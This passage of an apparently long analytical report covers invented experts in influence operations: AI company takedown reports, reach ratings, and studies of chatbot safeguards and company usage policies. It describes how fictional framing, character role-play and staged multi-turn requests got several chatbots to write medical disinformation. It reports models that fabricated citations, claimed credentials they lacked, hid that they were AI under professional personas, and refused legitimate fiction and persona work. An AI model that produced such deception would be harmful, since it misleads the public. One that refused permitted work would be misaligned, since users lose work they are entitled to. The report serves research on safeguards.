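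OpenAI says its models did not write the articles or the country reports. Some of the text that was not copied seems to have been machine-translated from a Slavic language. One report on Germany refers to "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because the translation program left *svetofor*, the Russian for "traffic light", untranslated. Germans called their coalition of red, yellow and green parties the "traffic light" coalition. OpenAI found only promotional uses of ChatGPT, so the faces and videos that Meta found presumably came from other tools.

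Some accounts of the case give ChatGPT a larger role. The summary above Brandt's article says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index. The article itself is more careful and says the operators used AI to promote the institute.

A safeguard that looked only for requests to invent an expert would have caught almost nothing in this case. Press officers at real think tanks routinely ask for LinkedIn posts about new articles. The instruction to remove traces of Russian was more suspicious, but a Russian student polishing an English essay might ask for much the same thing. The clearest deception was the list of experts, which appeared on a website that ChatGPT had not written.

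OpenAI uncovered the operation by reviewing accounts, matching their AI-generated posts to posts on public platforms and following the links to the institute. It could then compare the institute's articles with the originals. The discovery did not depend on a single suspicious request, and the operators had already published many of the posts by the time the pattern was visible.

### Other invented academics, journalists and lawyers

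Dr Manuel Godsin is probably the invented academic who got furthest. His author biography listed a doctorate from the University of Bergen and a post at the International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) connects him to an operation it named No Bell, after an article proposing the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize. The ChatGPT user had explained that the article was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team.

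Godsin's byline was on 53 articles, many of them on African news sites. He defended Russia's presence in the Central African Republic and accused a British charity of stirring up protests in South Africa. OpenAI found no trace of him in the Bergen university library or in Norway's national research database, which an editor could have searched in a minute or two. His photograph matched a St Petersburg law student's on a Russian legal networking site.

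ChatGPT did much more of the writing for No Bell than for the Burke Institute. It produced whole articles, and the user sometimes passed on corrections in Russian from a manager. The user asked for the style of a human journalist and sometimes for text without em-dashes, which many readers now take as a sign of AI. Someone garbled one article by removing the dashes by hand before a Ghanaian site published it. OpenAI describes requests for articles and posts but does not report a request to create Godsin himself. Someone could have added his name to the articles afterwards, so a filter for fake experts might have missed him as well.

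Such a filter would have been more likely to catch a scam that OpenAI calls False Witness. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms and offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to other scammers. Some "attorneys" worked for several firms at once. ChatGPT mostly translated messages, sometimes with instructions to sound like a lawyer, but it also made false attorney registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The scammers wanted money rather than influence, but the records and card are plainly fabricated credentials. OpenAI does not say how the scammers worded their requests for them.

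Influence operations can also use invented experts to approach real ones. In an operation OpenAI named Silver Lining Playbook, users who were probably in China drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong firm, Nimbus Hub Consulting. The emails invited American state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice. Several governments have warned that intelligence services recruit people this way. OpenAI's June 2025 report had described a similar operation, VAGue Focus, whose users posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts. These users asked ChatGPT for biographies, posts and help with a letter to a US senator. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the letter or the Nimbus emails.

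Some operations put more effort into an invented publication than into its writers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation whose promotional articles sometimes listed its own brand, Newstop Africa, alongside real news outlets, presumably to make it seem comparable. In Argentina, an operation supporting Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader, answered Rolling Stone's coverage of him with an article under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. OpenAI doesn't say whether the journalist exists. A Russian-speaking user had edited the article with ChatGPT the day before, and other accounts in the operation then cited it as a refutation of the magazine.

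Meta's cases include a fictitious research institute that polled Moldovans with leading questions and advertised the answers as statistics. Another case, a pro-Ukrainian network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, used language models to write articles and set up social media accounts for their nonexistent authors. OpenAI's more recent *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that relied on false journalists and a think tank.

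| Operation and report | Likely origin | Persona | AI's part | Audience reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAGue Focus (June 2025) | China | Journalists and analysts | Biographies, posts, translation | Unclear | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| No Bell (February 2026) | Russia | An academic, Manuel Godsin | Long articles and posts | African news sites, and about 3,000 followers on one Facebook page | OpenAI banned the account and Meta removed the pages |
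| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | Several countries, including Pakistan and Armenia | A journalist who may not exist | Editing, translation, comments | Regional news sites in Argentina | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| Silver Lining Playbook (February 2026) | China | Consultants | Emails | Unknown | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| False Witness (February 2026) | Cambodia | Lawyers | Messages, registration records, a bar card | An unknown number of fraud victims | OpenAI banned the accounts and the FBI warned the public |
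| Burke Institute (August 2026) | Russia | An institute, analysts, authors of papers | Posts, replies and logos from ChatGPT, faces and videos from other tools | About 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram, more on related Telegram channels | OpenAI banned the accounts and Meta removed 24 accounts and pages, but the website stayed online |
| Unnamed network (Meta, August 2026) | Ukraine and Bulgaria | Journalists | Articles | About 500 followers on Instagram | Meta removed 88 accounts |

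Many influence operators don't use invented experts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese operations, one of which used personas including mothers, students, clerks and immigrants to complain that data centres were driving up electricity prices. A complaint about household bills may be more convincing from someone who has to pay them than from a professor.

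### Borrowed voices and an invented biologist

Operators can also make a real academic appear to speak for them. Researchers at Reset Tech and Check First, two groups that study disinformation, documented a pro-Russian campaign known as Operation Overload. Its operators took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about a prize she had won, and used a cloned voice so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany.

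Anyone who looked up Bourdon would have found that she held a real university post, which Godsin did not. However, Bourdon's university had the original video on its YouTube channel, so a viewer who found it could see exactly what the operators had changed. The Burke Institute used real people's reputations more cautiously. It mostly attached real names to real research and did not make Polčák say anything outrageous, which may be one reason he had not heard about it.

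In 2021 Chinese state media quoted Wilson Edwards, a supposed Swiss biologist who had written on Facebook that the United States was pressuring scientists studying the origins of COVID-19. The Swiss embassy in Beijing replied that it could find no Swiss citizen of that name. Meta removed the account and the network promoting it. Few real users had engaged with the material, according to CyberScoop's *Meta scrubbed a fake scientist’s account that spread bogus COVID-19 claims*, but SiliconANGLE (2021) reports that Chinese government officials had interacted with it. The operation predated ChatGPT and needed only one short statement that newspapers could quote.

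### How investigators judge reach

OpenAI rates most of its influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. Nimmo has since investigated influence operations for Facebook and OpenAI. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up when its material spreads beyond where the operators posted it.

| Category | What has to happen | Example with OpenAI's rating |
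|---|---|---|
| 1 | The material stays in one community on one platform | The Chinese posts about tariffs and technology |
| 2 | It spreads to several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out | None of the cases here |
| 3 | It breaks out to several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | No Bell and Trolling Stone (both low end) |
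| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | None of the cases here |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or to calls for violence | None of the cases here |

The scale measures how far material has travelled, not how many people saw it. OpenAI put a Russian operation it calls Fish Food at the top end of Category 3. Fish Food supplied material to Rybar, a network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Godsin has far fewer followers but ranks higher because newspapers published him. This makes some sense, since newspaper readers haven't chosen to follow a Russian channel and are less likely to be on their guard. Even so, a Category 4 operation is not necessarily more dangerous than one in Category 3.

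One of Fish Food's users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular drew over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular drew 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. Six tweets with different wording are too few to prove this, but the difference in views is very large. If the same is true of invented experts, Godsin would benefit more from an editor with a large readership than from a better biography.

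A rating can also go out of date. OpenAI gave the Burke Institute a low Category 3 in August because typical posts attracted few views. Telegram channels connected with the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but only some mentioned the institute. In October, Šlerka reported that the index and several of the institute's studies had appeared in reputable media and academic texts. The journalists and academics who cited the index may never have seen one of ChatGPT's posts. On Nimmo's definitions, this spread would probably move the operation into Category 4.

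The scale was also not designed for operations that target chatbots. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes the Social Design Agency's plans for reference sites and phoney think tanks to shape both chatbots' answers and people's opinions. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that an American advertising firm, paid by Israel, runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 AI-written articles in under a month. Even with no followers, such an institute could affect what a chatbot tells people, as bixonimania did. Counting views would not reveal this, so an investigator would have to question chatbots.

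None of these measures shows whether anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. Measuring the effect of an invented analyst would also require separating the influence of the credentials from that of the argument, and no takedown report does this.

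### How far to trust takedown reports

The great advantage of these reports is that they draw on evidence only the companies can see. No journalist reading Godsin's columns could have known that a manager was correcting the drafts in Russian. The companies also share leads. Meta gave OpenAI the one that exposed No Bell, and OpenAI later gave Meta the one that led to the Burke personas. Outsiders can then check and add to what the companies publish, as Quiroz-Gutierrez and Šlerka did by contacting some of the institute's supposed experts. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, also reported that fake think-tank websites had amplified No Bell's material and that Microsoft's news portal MSN had republished some of the articles as expert analysis.

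Readers have to take OpenAI's private evidence largely on trust. OpenAI publishes a few screenshots and its judgement that an account "very likely" originated in Russia, but not the full prompts or the technical evidence. It also sometimes relies on what the operators wrote about themselves, and people reporting to a boss or a client have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI says repeatedly that it could not verify such claims.

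The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they do not always choose the largest. OpenAI devoted a whole report to two operations, one about tariffs and technology and one about data centres, although it gave the first the lowest rating on the scale and the second also gained little attention. OpenAI had a commercial and political interest in publicising them. A connected network had been spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, and OpenAI used the report to argue at some length for American "democratic AI". That does not make the findings wrong, but it means that published cases are a poor guide to the overall mix of operations.

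The figure of 34 copied articles out of 36 is not an estimate for the whole website, because the sample covered only articles linked to listed experts and OpenAI does not say how it chose them. It is still more than enough to show that the copying was routine.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI could match ChatGPT's text to articles on Argentine news sites but could not establish how the articles got there. Operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no prompts for any AI company to find. The companies' reports are therefore likely to overrepresent operators who use American chatbots, and perhaps careless ones.

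Published cases leave out operations that nobody caught. Meta says that every network in its report used generative AI in some form, and that detection based on behaviour and technical traces remains effective, since it found these networks that way. But a network that hid its behaviour and traces well enough would not be in the report. Meta's claim would be stronger if somebody had planted test networks and counted how many it found. For the same reason, counting published cases cannot show what share of influence operations use invented experts, or whether that share is rising.

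Brandt thinks AI companies should publish this kind of report regularly, as social media companies have learned to do. A regular schedule would make it harder to publish only the convenient cases. It would help more if each company also disclosed how many operations it had found but left out.

Refusals are especially easy to misread because the user may go ahead without the chatbot. In October 2025, a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. A couple of weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, which hardly anyone had viewed. If the user had taken the progress report to another chatbot, OpenAI's records would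 have shown only a successful refusal.

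## How text and voice models respond to such requests

Takedown reports document cases in which ChatGPT refused one operator and helped another, but not how often each happens. To measure this, researchers send the same requests to several chatbots and count how often each one refuses or complies. Most of these researchers have asked for false medical claims, sometimes with a made-up doctor, so their results are only indirect evidence of how chatbots respond to requests for invented experts.

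### Ninety requests to six chatbots

Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, tested six chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025. They sent each chatbot 90 requests for material supporting six false claims, including that sunscreen causes cancer and that vaccines cause autism. Thirty of the requests were direct. In another thirty, they asked the chatbot to play a character, which in the 2023 study on which the method was based was a doctor who knows that the claim is true. In the other thirty, they told the chatbot that the text was for fiction.

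Every request started a new conversation on the default settings. Two reviewers counted a response as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer, and they never disagreed. The table shows what share of each set of thirty requests produced disinformation.

| Chatbot (model) | Direct request | Character to play | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
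| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

Across all six chatbots, direct requests produced disinformation 26% of the time, compared with 49% for requests that gave the chatbot a character and 57% for those that used a fictional framing. Gemini accounts for much of the rise. It blocked all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of the 60 that used a character or fictional framing, so a test of direct requests alone would have rated it as highly as Claude. Modi and colleagues think its safeguards respond more to a request's phrasing than to its substance. Copilot, Grok and Meta AI also complied more often with fictional framing than with direct requests. Grok complied less often when given a character than when asked directly,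 for reasons that are unclear.

The zeros for ChatGPT and Claude are impressive, but 90 requests cannot establish that a chatbot never complies. If a chatbot wrote disinformation 3% of the time, about one in fifteen runs of 90 requests would still produce none. Somebody who wants a fake testimonial can also keep asking until the chatbot writes one.

Whether a chatbot complies seems to depend on more than its underlying model. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran OpenAI models, yet Copilot wrote disinformation for 60 of its 90 requests. Differences between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 may explain some of that gap. In September 2023, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by requesting 40 false articles about cancer from GPT-4 through each service (*Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, 2024). ChatGPT wrote all 40 and Copilot wrote none, so Microsoft's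 instructions or filters probably made the difference.

When the researchers tried again twelve weeks later, Copilot's safeguards failed and it produced disinformation too. Modi and colleagues write that these safeguards declined between 2023 and 2025, but the decline evidently began before the end of 2023.

### What the scores leave out

The reviewers scored only the medical claim. A chatbot could have invented Dr Farncombe, given her a post at a famous hospital and had her recommend eating less salt, and still passed because the advice is sound. It would also have passed if it had written her endorsement of the alkaline diet and added a note that the diet does not cure cancer. A chatbot with a perfect score might therefore still create fake doctors.

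The test also included no genuine requests for fiction, such as a novelist asking for speeches by a quack who is certain that the alkaline diet cures cancer. A chatbot that wrote those speeches without stepping out of the story could have counted as a failure, while one that refused to write about quacks at all would have received a perfect score of zero. The chatbots that scored zero may therefore have judged pretexts well or refused too much.

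The models in the table are also a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer ones, and nobody seems to have published results for them on the same test.

### Earlier tests that asked for clinicians

Bradley Menz, a pharmacist and researcher at Flinders University in Australia, had already used generative AI to invent clinicians in 2023. *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (2024) describes how he and his colleagues produced 102 disinformation articles in 65 minutes, including testimonials from clinicians and patients who did not exist. Menz told Medical Xpress (2023) that there were hundreds of these testimonials. The researchers had no special knowledge of how to get round a model's safeguards and relied on public information.

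In the September 2023 test, which Menz also led, researchers made 40 direct requests to each of three chatbots: ChatGPT, Google's Bard and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2. Every request was for an article that included a specialist's testimonial. The chatbots wrote 113 articles and refused seven times. The researchers point out that, with so few refusals, a user could easily get an article by asking again. They also reported the problem to the developers, who did not respond.

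These figures come close to measuring whether a chatbot will invent an oncologist, but each request also included a false claim about cancer, and either could have caused a refusal. The false claim was probably the main reason for refusals, since the refusal messages that Menz and colleagues describe mostly cite ethics or disinformation. Modi and colleagues adopted their requests from this study. If they kept the testimonials, many of the 238 responses they counted as disinformation must also contain invented clinicians, but they did not count those separately.

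One chatbot, Claude 2, objected to the role itself. It refused every request in 2023, and when the researchers tried to give it a character, it replied that it could not assume fictional roles. A chatbot that followed this rule would never play Dr Farncombe for a supplement seller, but it also couldn't play a doctor for somebody writing a hospital drama.

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also tested fictional framing in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*. They asked seven models from DeepSeek and OpenAI to support misleading medical statements. If a model refused, they said the text was for fiction, and if it refused again, they asked it to play a doctor. The study appeared in November 2026, but they entered the requests in February and March 2025, so the models are older than those in the table.

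The models complied with 126 of 350 direct requests, or 36%. They complied with 174 of the 224 they had refused after the researchers used one of the disguises. DeepSeek's two models complied with 73 of the 74 requests they had first refused, nearly always after the fictional framing. The doctor's role may look less effective than it was, because the researchers tried it only on requests that the models still refused under the fictional framing.

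The headline figures slightly overstate how often the models spread disinformation. The researchers used only 14 different statements, repeating them to make up 50 requests for each model. Some had no clear right answer, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, so a model that argued one side was not really spreading disinformation.

Yang and colleagues asked for two genuine papers to support each statement, but 336 of the 600 citations (56%) were to papers that did not exist. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote ordinary reviews of mental health topics and made up 35 of 176 citations (about 20%). The two figures are only roughly comparable because the models and subjects differ. But few real papers support a false statement, so a chatbot that agrees to defend one may well invent the rest, and an invented expert can end up with a false bibliography that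 nobody requested.

### Tests that come closer to the expert

No published test seems to measure whether a chatbot will invent an expert or a credential for a user to pass off as real. Researchers have tested some related behaviour, including whether a model playing an expert discloses that it is an AI.

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) told 16 open-weight models that they were a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. Each model then answered four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. Some models described medical school and surgical training they never had. Diep calls this "credential fabrication" but does not suggest that the models meant to deceive anyone.

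With neutral instructions, the models acknowledged being AI in over 99% of answers. With a profession they did so in 36%.

| Role given to the model | Answers that acknowledged being AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The neurosurgeon persona mentioned being AI in only 3.8% of its first answers. The wording of the instructions may explain part of the difference between professions, because the neurosurgeon's instructions stressed fame and 25 years of experience, while the financial adviser's mentioned hundreds of clients.

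The other 76% of the neurosurgeon's answers did not necessarily contain an invented career. Another model scored the answers only on whether they acknowledged being AI, so one that discussed the limits of surgery without mentioning AI or medical school would count as a failure to disclose. None of the questions asked directly whether the speaker was an AI, and the models had instructions to be human professionals.

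Still, anyone running a fake doctor could give a model the same instructions and let it answer questions about her career. Diep found that disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6% when the instructions also told the neurosurgeon to answer honestly if asked about its true nature. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The more specific instruction should help a company that wants an honest medical assistant with a professional manner, but a fraudster would leave it out.

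Invented experts can also serve a good purpose. Baxi used GPT-5.1 to generate nonexistent professors as traps for other models. ChatGPT was running the same model when it produced no disinformation for Modi and colleagues. One successful use does not give a refusal rate, but it suggests that a model's record on false health claims is a poor guide to whether it will make up a professor.

### Posts about things that do not exist

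Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tested ten much newer models. They wrote 540 false claims about invented people, products, places and ideas, including a seventh member of the pop group IVE and a Xiaomi wristband. The education and humanities category includes made-up scholars. Each model played a participant in an online discussion and had to write a persuasive post of 200 to 300 words for each claim.

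Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of the 540 posts and Claude Opus 5 refused three. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, refused none. That makes 16 refusals in 5,400 requests, or 0.3%.

The instructions made refusal less likely because they told the model that it believed the claim, and they did not say that the claim was false or that anybody would be harmed. A model might reasonably assume that a dull-sounding wristband exists. However, when the researchers asked the same models about the claims without giving them a role or evidence, none accepted more than 9.1%. The models therefore wrote many posts asserting claims they would otherwise have rejected or doubted. Some 135 of the claims were impossible, such as one about the largest prime number, so even Claude Sonnet 5 must have promoted at least 122 of them.

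Yu and colleagues report refusals by model, not by type of claim, so the models may have refused to advertise a made-up scholar more often than a made-up wristband. The study also used a closed simulation with no human readers, though this was not in the instructions. I would treat the 0.3% as evidence that models rarely check whether something exists before they advertise it, not as a refusal rate for fake doctors.

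The posts persuaded other models. In each trial, one model promoted the claim to five others, which could read its posts through a small simulated web. After ten rounds, GPT-5.5 accepted the claims about half the time and Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, about 94% of the time. In further trials with two smaller models, acceptance hardly changed after the promoter stopped posting, because its articles were still available. Fake think tanks aimed at chatbots might benefit in the same way, although the real web offers far more competing evidence than the simulated one.

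### Longer conversations and newer Claude models

A person building an invented expert may ask for the name, the biography and the posts in separate messages. Most of the tests so far used one or two messages. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) includes results from longer conversations, though Anthropic was testing its own products.

Anthropic sent its models 600 single requests about elections, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Anthropic then simulated conversations in which somebody built an influence operation step by step, using tactics such as fake personas and fabricated content. Opus 4.7 handled 94% of these appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 handled 90%. The lower scores suggest that people get further by asking in stages, but they combine fake personas with other tactics, so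 they do not show how often Claude created a false analyst.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human help. With their usual training and safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Two models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks when tested in versions without safeguards. The safeguards were evidently the main thing stopping these two models from doing much of the work.

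Anthropic reported later results in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report published with the model in July 2026. In a new set of long election conversations, Anthropic found fewer failed and borderline responses from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8. It also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds standing safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. Anthropic reported a similar benefit from the claude.ai instructions for Mythos 5.1 in September. As with Copilot and ChatGPT, the same model can behave differently depending on how people access it. Anyone producing biographies in bulk would have an obvious reason to use the programming interface.

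### False refusals

A chatbot could score perfectly on nearly all of these tests by refusing everything. Anthropic's election test is an exception because half of its requests are legitimate, and a model that refused those would score lower.

Anthropic also reports very low rates of false refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on requests related to its usage policy, but those requests cover much more than fictional professionals. Results can differ by subject even within one model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. The same system card reports that Sonnet 5 more often asks what something is for before making it, which could help with requests for invented experts. A user could explain that a fictional cardiologist is for a novel, though the model cannot check whether that is true.

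Independent evidence on personas comes from older models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) assigned 16 open-weight models personas based on gender, race, religion or disability, then gave them harmless tasks, such as rating how polite or offensive a text was. The models refused 1.4% of simple logic questions, 5.6% of politeness ratings and 14.7% of offensiveness ratings.

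The persona alone could cause a refusal. One model, Qwen1.5-32B, refused 17% of requests to rate offensiveness when it had a persona and none when it did not. The average refusal rate also depended on the persona, at about 15% for a Black person and 4% for an able-bodied person. A model that refuses harmless work for this reason is responding to surface features of the request, much as Gemini did when it accepted harmful work framed as fiction.

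Newer models often refused less, but not always. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests to rate offensiveness and the later Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%, whereas refusals rose from 0.2% in Gemma 7B to 13% in Gemma 2 9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and task matters more than the persona, and that earlier work had probably overstated the effect of personas. They did not test professional roles or ask for any fiction, so their percentages don't measure how often models refuse novelists.

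Researchers could run a better test by asking for the same cardiologist's biography several times and changing only the stated use. Some requests would mention a novel or a training exercise, others would mention a live product page, and some would give no purpose. They could then count how often a chatbot helped create a fake doctor for real use and how often it refused to create a fictional one. Requests with no stated purpose may be the most common, but they would be hard to score because the right response is not obvious.

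### Voices that belong to nobody

Voice companies have built their checks mostly to stop people from cloning a voice without the speaker's consent. Outside tests have found many of these checks weak. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried to make six tools speak false election claims in politicians' voices and got convincing clips in 193 of 240 attempts. One of the tools, ElevenLabs, blocked the American and British politicians but not those from the European Union. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, found that four of six cloning products had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. The products may have changed since these tests.

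*Alania-2* (2026) describes two levels of check in a Turkish speech generator. For a professional clone, the speaker has to read aloud live, and software checks that the voice matches. For an instant clone, the user only has to state that the speaker has consented, which the company records. The developers acknowledge that nothing else prevents misuse of instant clones. They have no specific policy on the voices of public figures beyond requiring consent, and they do not yet add a hidden watermark to the audio.

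Speakers can also try to protect their voices by altering recordings so that cloning tools copy them badly. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) presents one way to do this and reports tests on commercial services from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax, which needed only audio of a speaker to produce a clone. The average similarity score between the clone and the real voice fell from 0.689 to 0.203. If the University of Liverpool treated its recordings this way before posting them, David Taylor-Robinson's voice might be harder to clone.

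These protections do little about an invented cardiologist, because she has no recordings to protect and would not be on any list of blocked voices. A seller also doesn't need to clone anyone, because *Alania-2* comes with built-in voices that its developers designed to belong to no real person. This is a sensible precaution against impersonation, but it also gives someone inventing a doctor the voice they need.

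A seller who prefers a cloned voice could use their own or pay an actor. The actor could pass the live reading honestly, since it checks only whose voice it is, not whether that person has medical training. The recorded consent might still help investigators find a real person after a fraud. With a built-in voice, they would have only the customer account to trace.

The developers of *Alania-2* say that they label every response as AI-generated. The label applies to designed voices as well as clones, so it covers invented experts, which consent checks do not. But a seller might not pass the label on to customers, and it would not tell them that Dr Farncombe is invented. The false credential is in the script, so a consent check would treat a recording of the voice reading a train timetable the same as one of it claiming twenty-two years' experience of treating high blood pressure.

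## What company rules and laws forbid

A consent check cannot catch a false credential in a script, but most AI companies' written rules forbid false credentials in some way. The rules differ on whether they forbid creating an invented expert like Dr Farncombe or only using her to deceive people. The law mostly allows people to invent her, but it applies when they use her to help sell something or when a chatbot claims to have a qualification like hers.

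### Anthropic's rules, then and now

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who uses its Claude models, has two clauses on fake personas. The disinformation clause forbids creating them "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". The clause on deceptive campaigns forbids creating or operating fake personas, media outlets or organisations to mislead people about where a message comes from or how many people hold a view, and gives fake reviews as an example. Both clauses depend on the user's purpose, so neither covers inventing a cardiologist for a novel. The disinformation clause also exempts clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

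A later list of fraudulent practices covers professional credentials. Users may not make, buy or sell falsified documents such as fake licences, or "misrepresent professional credentials". The clause does not mention the user's purpose or exempt fiction. This should rarely matter to novelists, because a character who claims a medical degree does not misrepresent anyone's credentials to the reader. It matters more to a film's props department that wants a medical licence to hang on a surgery wall, because someone reading the clause strictly could call the prop a falsified document.

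The ban on creating false medical information also has no exemption, so read literally, it covers a quack's speeches in a novel. A sensible reviewer would presumably allow them, but the sentence protecting fiction is attached to the clause on personas.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, already banned fake personas and fake reviews but did not mention professional credentials or protect fiction. Its persona clause applied only to people acting "without consent or legal right". That condition makes sense for a real doctor, who can agree to the use of her name, but nobody can consent on behalf of an invented one. The current version has dropped the condition.

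Another change is that several clauses, which in 2024 forbade users to "create and disseminate" misleading information, now say "create or disseminate". Under the old wording, someone who wrote a misleading article but never published it had arguably not broken the rules. Under the current wording, writing it may be a violation.

The current policy also forbids seeding the web with material that misrepresents its authorship or independence in order to manipulate the sources that search engines and AI systems use. This covers a fake think tank created to influence chatbots, even if no human reads its work. The clause might also have prohibited the bixonimania hoax if Osmanovic Thunström's team had used Claude to write the preprints. She could reply that the paper included a disclosure that it was fiction, but the clause doesn't specify whether that is a defence.

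### How other companies word it

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, are shorter and do not mention personas. They ban using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Dr Farncombe's live product page would break that rule, but a draft of her biography might not. The policies also ban academic dishonesty and election interference. They do not expressly protect fiction, though a ban on deceit would hardly apply to a novel. *Using Operator in line with our policies*, OpenAI's guidance for its web-browsing agent, is more specific and lists fake storefronts and "false reviews or testimonials".

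One clause in OpenAI's usage policies forbids customers to state or imply that the AI itself "holds professional credentials or authorization". A clinic that advertised its chatbot as a board-certified cardiologist would break this rule even if the chatbot gave excellent advice. The clause does not cover a seller who has ChatGPT write Dr Farncombe's biography, because the seller is claiming the credentials for a supposed human being, but that seller would still have to answer for deceit.

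Google comes closest to an explicit ban on invented experts. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans facilitating "misleading claims of expertise or capability in sensitive areas", such as health, finance and the law, when the aim is to deceive. The clause would apply equally to a real person with an inflated CV. Interior design is probably not a sensitive area, but the policy's general ban on "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" would still apply to an invented interior designer. An earlier version of the policy also covered misleading claims of expertise, and Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes the rewrite as a simplification that added no new policies.

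Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, but it doesn't promise to. These exceptions are broader than Anthropic's exemption because they could cover a nursing instructor or a researcher as well as a novelist.

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for its Llama 3 models bans fake reviews and passing off the models' output as human work. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats both bans and also bans fraud, disinformation and impersonating "another individual" without consent. The impersonation clause does not cover an invented cardiologist, because she is not another individual, but the ban on passing off output as human work does, at least if a model wrote a column published under her name. Both policies are licence terms for open-weight models, so Meta is unlikely to see violations and has no account to close.

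SpaceXSI, the company formerly called xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and has the broadest wording. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "falsifying, forging, fabricating, or materially misrepresenting" identities, credentials and endorsements, among other things. The ban does not require intent to deceive and has no exemption for fiction, so read out of context, it would forbid inventing any character who has a job. However, the clause appears in a list of harmful and abusive activities, which suggests that SpaceXSI meant it to cover forgery rather than fiction. The strict wording also does not guarantee that Grok will refuse such requests, since it often wrote medical disinformation for Modi and colleagues.

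Voice companies have concentrated on impersonation. ElevenLabs tightened its rules on imitating public figures in February 2024, after somebody used its software to fake Joe Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) covers what users submit, what they create and how they use it, and treats attempted violations as violations. It also says the company considers the content's purpose and circumstances, so the same recording of Dr Farncombe could be acceptable in an audiobook but not in an advertisement.

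| Company | Does it forbid making the persona? | Does it forbid deceptive use? | Does it expressly protect fiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if the purpose is to mislead | Yes | Yes, if clearly disclosed, in one clause |
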